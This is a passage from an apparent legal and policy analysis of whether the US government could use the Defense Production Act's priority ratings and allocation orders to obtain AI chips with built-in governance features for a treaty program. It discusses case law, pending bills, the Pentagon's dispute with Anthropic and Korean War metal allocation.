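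Supporters of a broad reading can also point to energy. Farber (2026) argues in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the law makes renewable energy a national defense priority. He also describes the Act as a wartime measure that provides for fairly heavy-handed economic control. If national defense can include renewable energy, it seems odd to exclude hardware meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

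The opposing view is that these examples show how far presidents have stretched the Act. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention and that administrations of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* reported that money from the Act was going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Biden's critics had earlier objected to his use of the Act for clean energy.

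Grabow's objection has force as a policy argument, and both parties would probably raise it against a treaty program. It is weaker as a legal argument against a chip rating, because the energy examples mostly involve Title III subsidies and the Act's definition of national defense specifically includes energy production. The precedents also help the government less than they first seem to, since a president's use of the word "energy" to fund a pipeline does not establish that the Act covers AI treaties.

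Proposals to amend the definition also give both sides an argument. One bill in Congress would add housing, and another, H.R. 7688, would add public health emergencies. An opponent of chip ratings could argue that Congress amends the definition when it wants the Act to cover a new field. But presidents had used the Act for vaccines and baby formula without the public health amendment.

### The determination and the authorization

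President Obama's Executive Order 13603, signed in 2012, delegates the President's Title I powers to several departments. They can use those powers only for programs that one of three Secretaries has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides on military programs, foreign military assistance and space. The Secretary of Energy decides on energy programs. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides on all other programs, and so would decide on most versions of a treaty program.

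Commerce runs DPAS but cannot make this determination for itself. If Commerce, which also handles export controls on chips, became the main sponsor of governance-equipped chips, it would still need the Secretary of Homeland Security to sign the determination.

The order does not require a public hearing or a vote in Congress, so a willing Secretary could act within days. A detailed determination would take longer but would hold up better in court. In it, the Secretary would need to identify the hazard, explain why the chips reduce it and specify how many the program needs. Those reasons would also help the agency justify its delivery dates.

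Once a Secretary has made the determination, authorization is fairly simple for an agency that already has rating authority from Commerce. Homeland Security has that authority, so it could place rated orders for chips it bought itself. A cloud company would need specific permission. DPAS has separate procedures for chips going abroad, under which the Pentagon sponsors military requests and Homeland Security sponsors those for critical infrastructure.

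### How courts would treat a rating

Courts have generally given the government broad discretion under the Act. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), Eastern sued over passenger jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. McDonnell Douglas argued that it had put military work first, often because officials had asked it to without issuing a formal rating. A federal appeals court accepted that the Act could cover such informal priorities and overturned the jury's award to Eastern. A cloud company that lost its place in the queue to a formally rated order would have a weaker claim than Eastern did.

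The Supreme Court has also made the President's own findings hard to challenge. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) it held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law most people use to challenge federal decisions. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) it held that courts cannot review how the President uses discretion that a statute gives him. Title I gives him considerable discretion by letting him act when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

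A Secretary's determination has less protection from court review. The Act exempts its regulations from the general rulemaking procedures, but not from the separate chapter on court review. A chipmaker could therefore argue that the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or misread the definition. An administration that expected a lawsuit might have the President sign the determination instead.

Even then, a court could ask whether the program fits the definition. Judges usually defer on whether a measure is needed for defense, because that depends on military and diplomatic judgment. But the meaning of "emergency preparedness" is a legal question, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. The ruling hardly affects chips for military data centers, but it makes the commercial cloud program legally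 riskier than before.

The most relevant recent ruling on emergency economic powers is *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. The Court ruled on what that law allows a president to do in an emergency and did not reject his finding that one existed, so the decision changes little about how courts review a president's findings. But it shows that the Court will not read a large economic power into general words in an emergency law.

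A priority rating is easier to defend legally than those tariffs because Title I expressly grants the power to put some contracts ahead of others, rather than leaving the government to infer it from a general phrase. An opponent would have to challenge the use of that power for an AI treaty, and could argue that Congress never expected the Act to reach so far.

That argument draws on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Court looks for clear permission from Congress before accepting a claim of vast economic power. An order for 20,000 wafers would be too small to trigger the doctrine, but a program that took over much of the AI chip supply for several years might be large enough. Only three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority relied on the doctrine, however, and the three dissenters thought it did not apply to foreign affairs, so a program that carried out a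 treaty could have a reasonable chance of avoiding it.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is a better guide to what would go wrong if the program did not fit the Act. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, despite the wartime need for steel, because no law gave him that power. A president who gave priority to treaty chips that fell outside the Act's definition of national defense would be in a similar position, however serious the danger from AI.

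Delay would probably help the government, because the hypothetical plant could easily finish its wafers before a full lawsuit ended. A judge could suspend the rating in the meantime, but might hesitate if officials said that doing so endangered national security. The chipmaker would have little reason to sue on its customers' behalf, because section 707 protects it if it complies.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

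H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The full House had not passed it by mid-August, and the Senate had no matching bill.

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to national emergencies declared by the President, declared natural disasters, and public health emergencies. On this reading, an AI treaty would not by itself support a rating. The President would have to declare a national emergency over AI, or link the program to an existing one.

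The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests a narrower effect. The bill adds the emergency requirement to section 101(b), which applies when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, but not to section 101(a), which contains the basic power to give contracts priority. If courts followed the text, an agency could still place a rated order for governance-equipped chips without a declared emergency, but would need one to control who in the civilian market could get AI chips.

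The narrower reading is more convincing, because most rated contracts are routine military purchases. It seems unlikely that a committee would vote unanimously to make all of them depend on an emergency, and the research service reports no such aim. But the research service's reading could influence agency lawyers, and Congress could change the wording before passing the bill.

The emergency requirement might not be a major obstacle. A president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval, and Congress normally needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end it over a veto. President Biden declared one in August 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including semiconductors and AI. An emergency declared over competition with China would be an awkward basis for a treaty that China had joined, so a new declaration, which the President would have to renew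 every year, would make more sense.

A smaller change in H.R. 7688 could cause more trouble. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from Title I, which now covers what is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The government would then have to show that it needed governance-equipped chips, whereas now it can argue that they would be useful. Opponents could cite Koopmanschap and Barten's view that governments can supervise chips in monitored sites without new hardware. The government would have a better case for chips outside such sites.

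The bill would also send every lawsuit over an action under the Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This would stop opponents from choosing a friendlier court and might produce a final ruling sooner. A new subcommittee would study technologies such as AI and semiconductors, but it could not add them to the definition of national defense.

H.R. 7688 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first, alone or as part of another bill. Its sponsors come from both parties, so a new version is quite possible under the incoming Democratic majorities. Even a five-year extension could be too short for a program starting from scratch. By the estimates Ansari cites, designing the chips and getting enough of them into use would take at least five and a half years, so a program begun in January 2027 would still be unfinished when the powers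 expired in September 2031.

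## Whether the government can order features a chipmaker does not sell

A priority rating affects how soon a supplier fills an order. It is much less settled whether the government can also use the Act to dictate what the supplier makes. An agency with a valid rating can get ordinary accelerators ahead of a cloud company, but an agency that wants a built-in licensing circuit is ordering a feature no chipmaker sells.

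In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two sets of powers in section 101(a) of the Act. The first is the familiar priority power, which agencies also use for software and IT services. The second lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept and perform contracts if he finds them capable of doing so. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls these broader powers "largely untested".

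### The rule on items a supplier does not supply

Under the DPAS regulation, a supplier may refuse a rated order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The regulation defines "item" to include almost anything a company could sell, from raw materials and components to technical information. The supplier must treat its customers alike, so a chipmaker that has sold chips with a licensing circuit to one customer could hardly tell an agency that it doesn't supply them.

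The Bureau of Industry and Security discusses the rule in an example where a supplier had changed the specifications of a raw material and a contractor needed the old version for a rated contract. The bureau said it "cannot compel a company to produce an item that it does not supply". But it would not say whether the old and new versions were different items without knowing more about the inputs and manufacturing procedures. A changed specification therefore does not always make a new item. For chips, this suggests that a court or agency should look at how the company makes the chip as well as what the chip does.

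The government may be able to get around the rule, because the regulation's grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The bureau's answer about the raw material does not mention this exception. Commerce could try to direct a chipmaker to accept the order, or could amend the regulation. The chipmaker would then have to argue that the Act itself does not authorize such an order.

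Lawyers disagree about whether the government can order features a chipmaker does not sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker himself thinks such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and he and Rozenshtein agree that it isn't. The government's best reply is that Congress told the President to consider whether a company is capable of doing the work, not whether it already sells the product. The major questions doctrine would count against the government, although the Act clearly authorizes some compulsion.

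Baker's reading is probably safer to plan around, because Commerce's published guidance is closer to it than to FEMA's. If Commerce departed from that guidance for this order, a judge would want to know why.

### A finished chip that needs new firmware

Suppose an accelerator already contains the hardware to enforce a usage licence, such as a secret key and a tamper-resistant counter, but its firmware doesn't use that hardware. An agency then places a rated order for the chip with new firmware that does.

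The chipmaker would have no good grounds for refusing to supply the chips, because they are physically identical to the ones it sells to everyone else. It could probably refuse to write the firmware if it had never offered anything similar. The agency could not use its own firmware instead, because the chip would reject any that the chipmaker had not signed. If the chipmaker refused, the agency would get only priority delivery of ordinary accelerators.

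The government would argue that firmware is part of a product the company already supplies. Chipmakers update firmware routinely, and nobody thinks each update creates a new chip. The manufacturing procedures, which the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know about in the raw material case, would not change. This argument is fairly strong for a small change, such as having the chip sign a reply to a location check, but weaker for a complete licensing system, which would need new security code, a way to issue licences and a lot of testing.

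A similar problem arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that does not itself authorize anyone to compel production. Rozenshtein thinks that the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, but that courts might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

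The government may not need to win this argument if it wants only location tracking. Nvidia already supplies Fleet Intelligence, so it could not easily refuse a rated order for accelerators with that software by saying it doesn't offer the software.

### A current chip with modified logic

If the agency wanted a current accelerator with licensing blocks added to its circuits, as in the design Ansari describes, the factory would use the same machines and materials, but it would need new photomasks, the templates for printing the circuit onto the wafer. The chip's designer would have to revise the layout and test it again.

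A designer such as Nvidia could probably refuse a rated order for chips with built-in governance features. It has never sold such a chip, and making one would take new engineering work as well as a place in the production schedule.

One provision lets a buyer make "a minor variation in size or design" to a rated order before production starts without turning it into a new order. The government could argue that adding the licensing blocks is a minor variation because they would use so few of the chip's transistors. But the provision covers whether an amended order keeps its place in the queue, not what a supplier has to make. The small share of transistors is also a poor measure of the change, because each block protects essential logic and a mistake in the blocks could stop the whole chip from working.

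A foundry, unlike a designer, manufactures chips that other companies have designed, so it can't refuse a layout merely because it has never made it before. If a willing designer had the modified chip's design ready and a foundry in the United States already ran the right process, the foundry would probably have to accept a rated order for the chip. It could still insist on its regular terms, such as payment for the photomasks and compliance with its design rules.

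An agency could look for a designer more cooperative than Nvidia, but that company could not modify Nvidia's chip without Nvidia's design files. The agency might try to order the files, since technical information counts as an item. Nvidia could presumably refuse on another permitted ground, that it produces the files only for its own use and has not sold them in the past two years.

### A new design

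The ground for refusal is strongest for an accelerator designed from scratch around governance features, because no company supplies such a chip and nobody could plausibly describe it as a version of an existing product. The chipmaker would not have to show that it was incapable of making the chip.

The government would have to rely on the President's power to require a capable company to fill an order, probably together with a direction from the Commerce Department. It could argue that Nvidia regularly designs new accelerators and has the engineers to design one with governance features. That would be good evidence that Nvidia is capable, but it would not settle whether the Act covers products the company has never offered.

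A legal victory might not get the government the chip much sooner, because it would not shorten the design and testing. A company that opposed the project could also prolong that work by asking for extra rounds of testing.

### Rating the engineering work

An agency could place a rated order for the design work instead of the chip. The Act supports this fairly directly, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, according to Rozenshtein.

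A supplier may refuse an order for a service it does not perform. A firm that designs chips for paying clients would generally have to accept a rated design contract. Nvidia could argue that it designs its own products and does not sell design services to others. The government would answer that Nvidia performs chip design every day, whoever the customer is. I expect Nvidia's argument to be stronger for a completely new chip than for help with an existing one, because companies often give customers some engineering support with products they sell. A design contract that Nvidia entered willingly, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would avoid this dispute.

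### General Motors and the ventilators

On 27 March 2020, President Trump directed the health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors, a carmaker that did not sell ventilators, accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The order looks at first like a precedent for making a company build something new.

But GM was already arranging with Ventec Life Systems, an established ventilator company, to build Ventec's machines at a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Trump complained that GM was wasting time, so the disagreement was about the pace and terms of the deal rather than whether GM would make ventilators. The health department's contract with GM followed in April.

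The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a chipmaker refused. It is a better precedent for a cooperative project in which one company supplies a working design and another the factory. A similar project for chips would be harder, because Ventec already had a product on the market when GM joined it.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came closer to testing the limits of the Act in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

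On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday evening to back down. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it tailor Claude to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security (Security Management, *Anthropic Refusal*).

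The legal problem is much the same whether the government wants to remove restrictions, as the Pentagon did, or add them, as a treaty program would, because in both cases it wants a version of a product that the company does not offer. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have been making.

The milder demand was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this changed only the terms of sale, and cite its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of what it sold, and that it didn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. It could also point out that the regulation lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein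 thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

The more extreme demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have described retraining as the development of a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein thinks courts might not accept this. Retraining also raises the unsettled question of whether a company's choices about how its model behaves are protected speech. A chipmaker would find it harder to argue that its choices about a usage meter are protected speech.

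A defense consultant told Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the Act speeds up the supply of commercially available products, whereas the Pentagon's version of Claude was custom software for sensitive government work. A chipmaker could easily make the same argument about a chip designed for treaty inspectors.

In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert named Dodge said it would be "without precedent" for the government to use the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

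Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out its other threat. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic challenged two separate designations in court. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the one that depended on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". A permanent injunction still blocks that designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government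 opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

None of these rulings decides whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to change its product. The Pentagon may have excluded Anthropic instead because it had doubts about the Act, or because exclusion was the quicker punishment. The threat did not make Anthropic give in, although Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can sometimes get results through consultation.

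The September ruling could also create problems for chips with governance features. The law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate the design or operation of certain IT products. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A licensing circuit is also a restriction built into a product, so a defense secretary who distrusted an AI treaty could try to exclude chips with licensing circuits, even if another agency had asked for those circuits.

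### Laws and licences that could require the features

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by requiring the features directly. The Chip Security Act comes closest to doing so. Its chances improved on 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott approved attaching it to the annual defense bill. He was the last congressional leader whose approval was needed. Eastland reported that the negotiators had made few changes to the act. The defense bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

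The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. According to Rehman, Commerce would choose among roughly four options, and one would be enough. If it chose regular location signals from the chip, manufacturers would have to offer something close to location verification, but if it chose inspections, they could keep selling the same chips.

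The bill aims to detect smuggling to places such as China, a narrower purpose than an AI treaty would have. It would therefore not require features in chips for American data centers or make a chip report what it was computing. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

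Export licences are a second possible tool. Commerce has broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips, and on 17 November it said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It could try to make a governance feature a condition of a licence to sell there. A company could give up those sales rather than add the feature, so the strength of the condition would depend on how much the market was worth.

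Chip sales to China give the government little leverage of this kind. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from the country, and it has stopped selling the H200 chips that the government had licensed for sale there. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass in the same defense bill, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During such a ban, Commerce could not attach conditions to licences for those sales, because it would not be issuing any.

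Pressure from Congress seems to affect Nvidia. The company announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds three days before its chief executive testified to senators, while Congress was negotiating the bill. It may also have been responding to a scandal over its links to China. But it had long resisted tighter controls, and it accepted this one without a formal order under the Defense Production Act.

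### When a rating could follow

Once a chipmaker sells AI chips with built-in governance features to anyone, it can no longer easily refuse a rated order for those chips by saying it doesn't supply them. The agency would still need a valid national defense program and the money to pay for the chips, but it would be using the rating as ratings are normally used, to get an existing product sooner.

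The government could buy the first batch of chips with governance features under an ordinary development contract, without waiting for a mandate, or use a Title III purchase commitment to give the chipmaker a reason to develop them. The company might later dispute whether one batch of prototypes was enough to make the chip an item it "supplies". The agency could reduce that risk by writing an option for larger, rated orders into the original contract, while the company still wanted the work.

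A mandate could also make the rating less important. If Commerce required a hardware feature in every exported accelerator, chipmakers might find it simpler to put the feature in all their accelerators than to make separate versions. Every new accelerator would then have the feature, so a rating would no longer be needed to get such chips made, though it could still put a treaty agency's order ahead of a cloud company's.

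## Reserving or dividing chip capacity by allocation order

Besides ranking contracts, the government can use Title I to decide how much of a supply or a plant's capacity goes to each use. Under DPAS, only the Commerce Department can sign such an allocation order.

A company has less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. The DPAS text in the eCFR lists when a company may refuse a rated order, but has no such list for allocations. A company that can't comply fully with an allocation order must tell Commerce at once, explain why, and comply as far as it can.

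### The three kinds of order on one packaging line

Suppose a plant in the United States can package 10,000 accelerators a week and commercial customers have booked all of that capacity. Commerce could intervene with a set-aside, a directive or an allotment.

A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity "in anticipation of the receipt of rated orders". Commerce could reserve 2,000 slots a week for governance-equipped chips for 26 weeks, enough for 52,000 chips. An agency would still have to place rated orders to use the slots, and a chipmaker that had never sold such a chip could refuse those orders. The advantage of a set-aside is that Commerce can hold the slots before anyone has a chip to order.

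A directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. DPAS also uses the word for orders that settle conflicts between rated contracts. Commerce could direct the plant to stop packaging ordinary accelerators for a month, or to package governance-equipped chips on a line that now packages networking chips, though the second directive would achieve little if that line lacked the right equipment.

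An allotment sets the maximum quantity for a specific use. Commerce could cap ordinary accelerators at 8,000 a week. This would free the same 2,000 slots as the set-aside, but the plant could fill them with networking chips or leave them empty. An allotment is also defined as a quantity authorized "for a specific use to promote the national defense", and a cloud company's ordinary accelerators may not be such a use, so a directive to reduce production would probably be safer.

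Commerce can issue allocation orders only if ratings cannot meet defense needs, or if relying on ratings would cause a severe, prolonged disruption in supplies for normal economic activity. It must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers, and it may not require any company to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That rule is hard to apply if only one plant can do the work.

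Before issuing an allocation order, Commerce must write a plan that lists the companies and capacity affected, gives the percentage or quantity for each purpose, and evaluates the effect on the civilian market. The plan must also explain how the allocation relates to orders the companies already have. Each allocation order needs a start date and an end date.

### When section 101(b) applies

Section 101(b) of the Act restricts the government's power to decide who in the civilian market gets a product. Before using this power, the President must find that the product is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The President must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without "significant dislocation of the normal distribution of such material in the civilian market", severe enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

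The statute requires these findings when the government wants to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The DPAS provision in the eCFR, *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market*, requires them for the same purpose and says the President himself must approve the Commerce Secretary's written findings. But the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 report on the DPA Modernization Act describes the findings as a condition on any use of Title I.

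The research service's version is hard to reconcile with practice. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Pentagon puts a rating on nearly all its eligible contracts as a standard clause, and it would be absurd for the President to find civilian hardship behind each one. *After the EPAA* (1981), an energy-law article, also lists two separate powers over oil: allocating it to meet defense requirements, and regulating civilian distribution to ease the resulting hardship.

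A broader reading has some support in a 2021 Justice Department memo, which said that the powers in section 101 are "limited by" section 101(b). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) withdrew any suggestion that this limit applies to the Act's special energy power, but did not change the rest of the statement. However, the memo's phrase is also consistent with a limit that applies only when the government tries to control the civilian market.

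On the narrower reading, an agency could buy governance-equipped accelerators with a rated order, and Commerce could reserve packaging slots for them, without the President finding anything about civilian hardship. On the research service's reading, even the rated order would require both findings. On either reading, the President would have to make both findings before the government could divide the remaining accelerators among cloud companies, universities and other buyers.

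A large set-aside at the only US plant able to package accelerators falls between these cases. Commerce would be deciding how many chips civilian buyers could have in total, though not which buyers got them. The government could argue that section 101(b) concerns materials, whereas it was reserving a facility. A court might not accept such a fine distinction if the set-aside took most of the plant's capacity.

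The findings also fit a treaty program poorly. To control the distribution of ordinary accelerators, the President would have to find that national defense requires those chips and that this need cannot otherwise be met, but the treaty program needs chips with governance features. The government could define the material as all advanced accelerators, with or without those features, but it would then have to explain why defense needs for the whole category were going unmet. The government would also struggle to show dislocation or hardship if the program were small enough to leave the civilian market mostly alone.

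### How the government divided metals in the Korean War

The government last allocated materials across a large part of the economy under the Controlled Materials Plan of 1951 to 1953. The plan copied one from the Second World War, when officials had given so many orders high priority ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed a factory its steel. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow (2025) quotes President Truman as saying the 1950 law would get defense manufacturers steel, aluminum and copper, and let the government cut production of non-essential civilian goods. The plan covered those three metals because few factories could make much without at least one of them.

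The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, started the plan on 1 July 1951. Each quarter, "claimant agencies" reported how many tons of metal they needed. The Defense Department claimed metal for weapons and the Atomic Energy Commission for nuclear plants, while other agencies filed claims for civilian industries such as oil and electric power. The agencies based their claims largely on how much metal manufacturers reported using in each product.

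A separate body, the Defense Production Administration, compared the claims with expected supply, cut them to fit, and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its tonnage among its main contractors, who passed shares to subcontractors. A company placing an order with a mill cited its allotment, and the mill normally had to accept the order if it had capacity. Makers of standard parts, such as electric motors, received metal directly from the National Production Authority, because nobody could easily trace each motor to a particular tank or power station.

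An allotment gave a company permission to buy metal but did not guarantee that the mill would have any. Agencies that expected cuts had a reason to overstate their needs. Officials sometimes allotted more than the mills could produce because they assumed some companies would not use their full share, and companies then had to search for a mill with spare capacity. In the summer of 1952, a strike shut most of the steel industry for 53 days and invalidated the supply estimates behind that quarter's allotments.

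The plan ended in June 1953. By then the government's efforts to expand production were making the metals less scarce. Schadlow puts US aluminum output at 720,000 tons a year in 1950 and 1.5 million by 1954. Commerce kept a smaller system for military metals and merged it into DPAS in 1984.

### Why chip capacity is harder to divide

In 1951, officials could redirect copper from one manufacturer to another. This was not always simple, because metals came in many shapes and alloys, but a mill could usually use much the same equipment to supply a tank maker and a refrigerator maker. A processor die made for an Nvidia accelerator, however, cannot be used in another company's chip. Once a foundry has printed a design on a wafer, an allocation order can change who receives the chips but not their design.

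Commerce would therefore do better to divide capacity than chips. Before production starts, a foundry can give a wafer slot to any design that uses the same manufacturing process. Packaging slots are less flexible because designs differ in size, number of memory stacks and the parts that connect them. A plant also has to run trials on a new design before packaging it in volume.

Capacity also can't be stored. If a tank factory started late in 1951, its copper could wait in a warehouse, but a packaging line can't recover an unused week. If the governance-equipped chips in the earlier example arrived eight weeks after the set-aside began, the plant would have lost 16,000 slots, enough to package 16,000 ordinary accelerators. Commerce could reduce the waste by letting the plant use a reserved slot for other orders if no dies for it had arrived two weeks ahead.

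The parts must also arrive together. If each chip needed eight memory stacks, making 2,000 chips a week would take 16,000 stacks. With only 8,000, the reserved line would run at half capacity no matter how many dies it had. Officials faced a similar problem with products that needed all three metals, but they could allot the metals together. Commerce would have to coordinate wafers, memory and packaging, and it could allocate only what falls under US jurisdiction.

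Chips are easier to allocate in one respect, because only a handful of companies design and make accelerators, while the Controlled Materials Plan had to cover a huge number of manufacturers. Commerce could ask each company for its production schedule and check the answers against one another. It would still depend on the companies' engineers to tell it which production lines could do which work.

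A voluntary reserve might avoid some of these problems. Neenan and Nicastro describe the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, created in 1951, in which airlines make aircraft available for military crises in return for preference in the Pentagon's peacetime business. Packaging companies could similarly promise a share of their capacity in return for government work. They could also test the new chips on their lines before the government called on the reserve.

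### When the government last used the power

The federal government took allocation action during the pandemic. Neenan and Nicastro wrote in 2023 that no president had done so since the end of the Cold War, but their claim was out of date because the government report they cite covers 2017.

In March 2020, President Trump made the section 101(b) findings for medical supplies such as protective equipment and ventilators. According to FEMA's *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020), a second order let the Secretary of Homeland Security allocate medical resources, including by controlling their distribution in the civilian market. In April, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* reserved five types of protective equipment for domestic use, so companies could not export them without FEMA's approval. FEMA called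 the rule an allocation order and, at the end of the year, extended it to 30 June 2021.

The most recent clear example is the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* of 13 March 2026. It required Sable Offshore, an oil company, to allocate space on its California pipeline to oil from an offshore field and start carrying it immediately. The pipeline had been shut since a spill in 2015, and Sable had asked for the order because California's rules were blocking a restart. The department relied on the general power in section 101(a) and the separate energy power in section 101(c), and did not mention section 101(b).

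Ten days earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had interpreted the allocation power very broadly. The Act lets the President allocate services, which it defines to include any effort needed to develop or produce an industrial resource. The office concluded that he can therefore allocate "productive capacity itself" and compel production. It also thought courts probably could not review a finding that such an order was necessary, even if a Secretary rather than the President made the finding.

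This opinion gives the government its best argument for ordering a feature that a chipmaker does not sell. Commerce could call the design of a licensing circuit a service and allocate the time of the chipmaker's engineers to it. But the opinion dealt with an existing pipeline, a familiar product and a willing company, and ordering Nvidia to invent something would go much further. The opinion also does not bind the courts.

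Judges have so far disagreed about the Sable order, or at least emphasized different parts of the law. On 19 August, Judge Stephen Wilson agreed with the government that the order overrides conflicting state law, and California appealed. A month earlier, Judge Dolly Gee had dismissed a related lawsuit by Sable because the company had not identified any contracts that would lose priority under the order. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) quotes a former Justice Department lawyer who sees "tension" between the two rulings and a law professor who is not sure they conflict. A chipmaker could cite Gee's ruling to challenge a set-aside made before any orders existed, although her reasoning concerned the priority power, which expressly refers to contracts.

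### Ratings and allocations compared

| | Priority rating | Allocation order |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agency can place one as soon as it has an approved program and funding | Commerce must write a plan first, and the President must approve any general control of the civilian market |
| Information needed | Mainly the item, quantity and delivery date | Capacity, existing orders and civilian effects at every company covered |
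| Legal exposure | Low for routine military orders, higher for a treaty program | Higher, because the government has used the power rarely and courts have said little about it |
| Effect on ordinary chips | Delays only those in the way of the rated order | Can cap or stop them directly |

The government can issue an allocation order quickly in an emergency. FEMA published its export rule within weeks of receiving the power. In calmer conditions, the Energy Department took three months to act on Sable's request, which involved only one company, and that company wanted the order. A plan covering several chip companies that opposed it would probably take longer, although Commerce could prepare most of it while engineers were still designing the chips.

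The last row of the table matters most for a treaty meant to limit AI development. If an agency places rated orders for 2,000 packages a week, the plant in the example makes 8,000 ordinary accelerators instead of 10,000. If the plant then expands to 12,000 packages a week, ordinary output returns to 10,000 unless a cap holds it at 8,000.

But Commerce's rules make such a cap hard to justify because they treat allocation as a remedy for shortages. If ratings already supplied all the governance-equipped chips the treaty needed without much disruption, Commerce could not use an allocation order just to keep ordinary accelerators scarce. It could try to amend DPAS, but a cap on the whole market would still have to satisfy section 101(b), under which the test is whether defense needs more of a material, not whether civilians should have less. A government that wanted fewer ordinary accelerators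 would have a stronger legal basis if Congress passed a new law.

A priority rating is the better first choice for getting governance-equipped chips made. A set-aside is worth the trouble if the government knows roughly when the chips will be ready, needs many of them at once, and expects the packaging lines to be full.

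## How far the law reaches TSMC and other foreign suppliers

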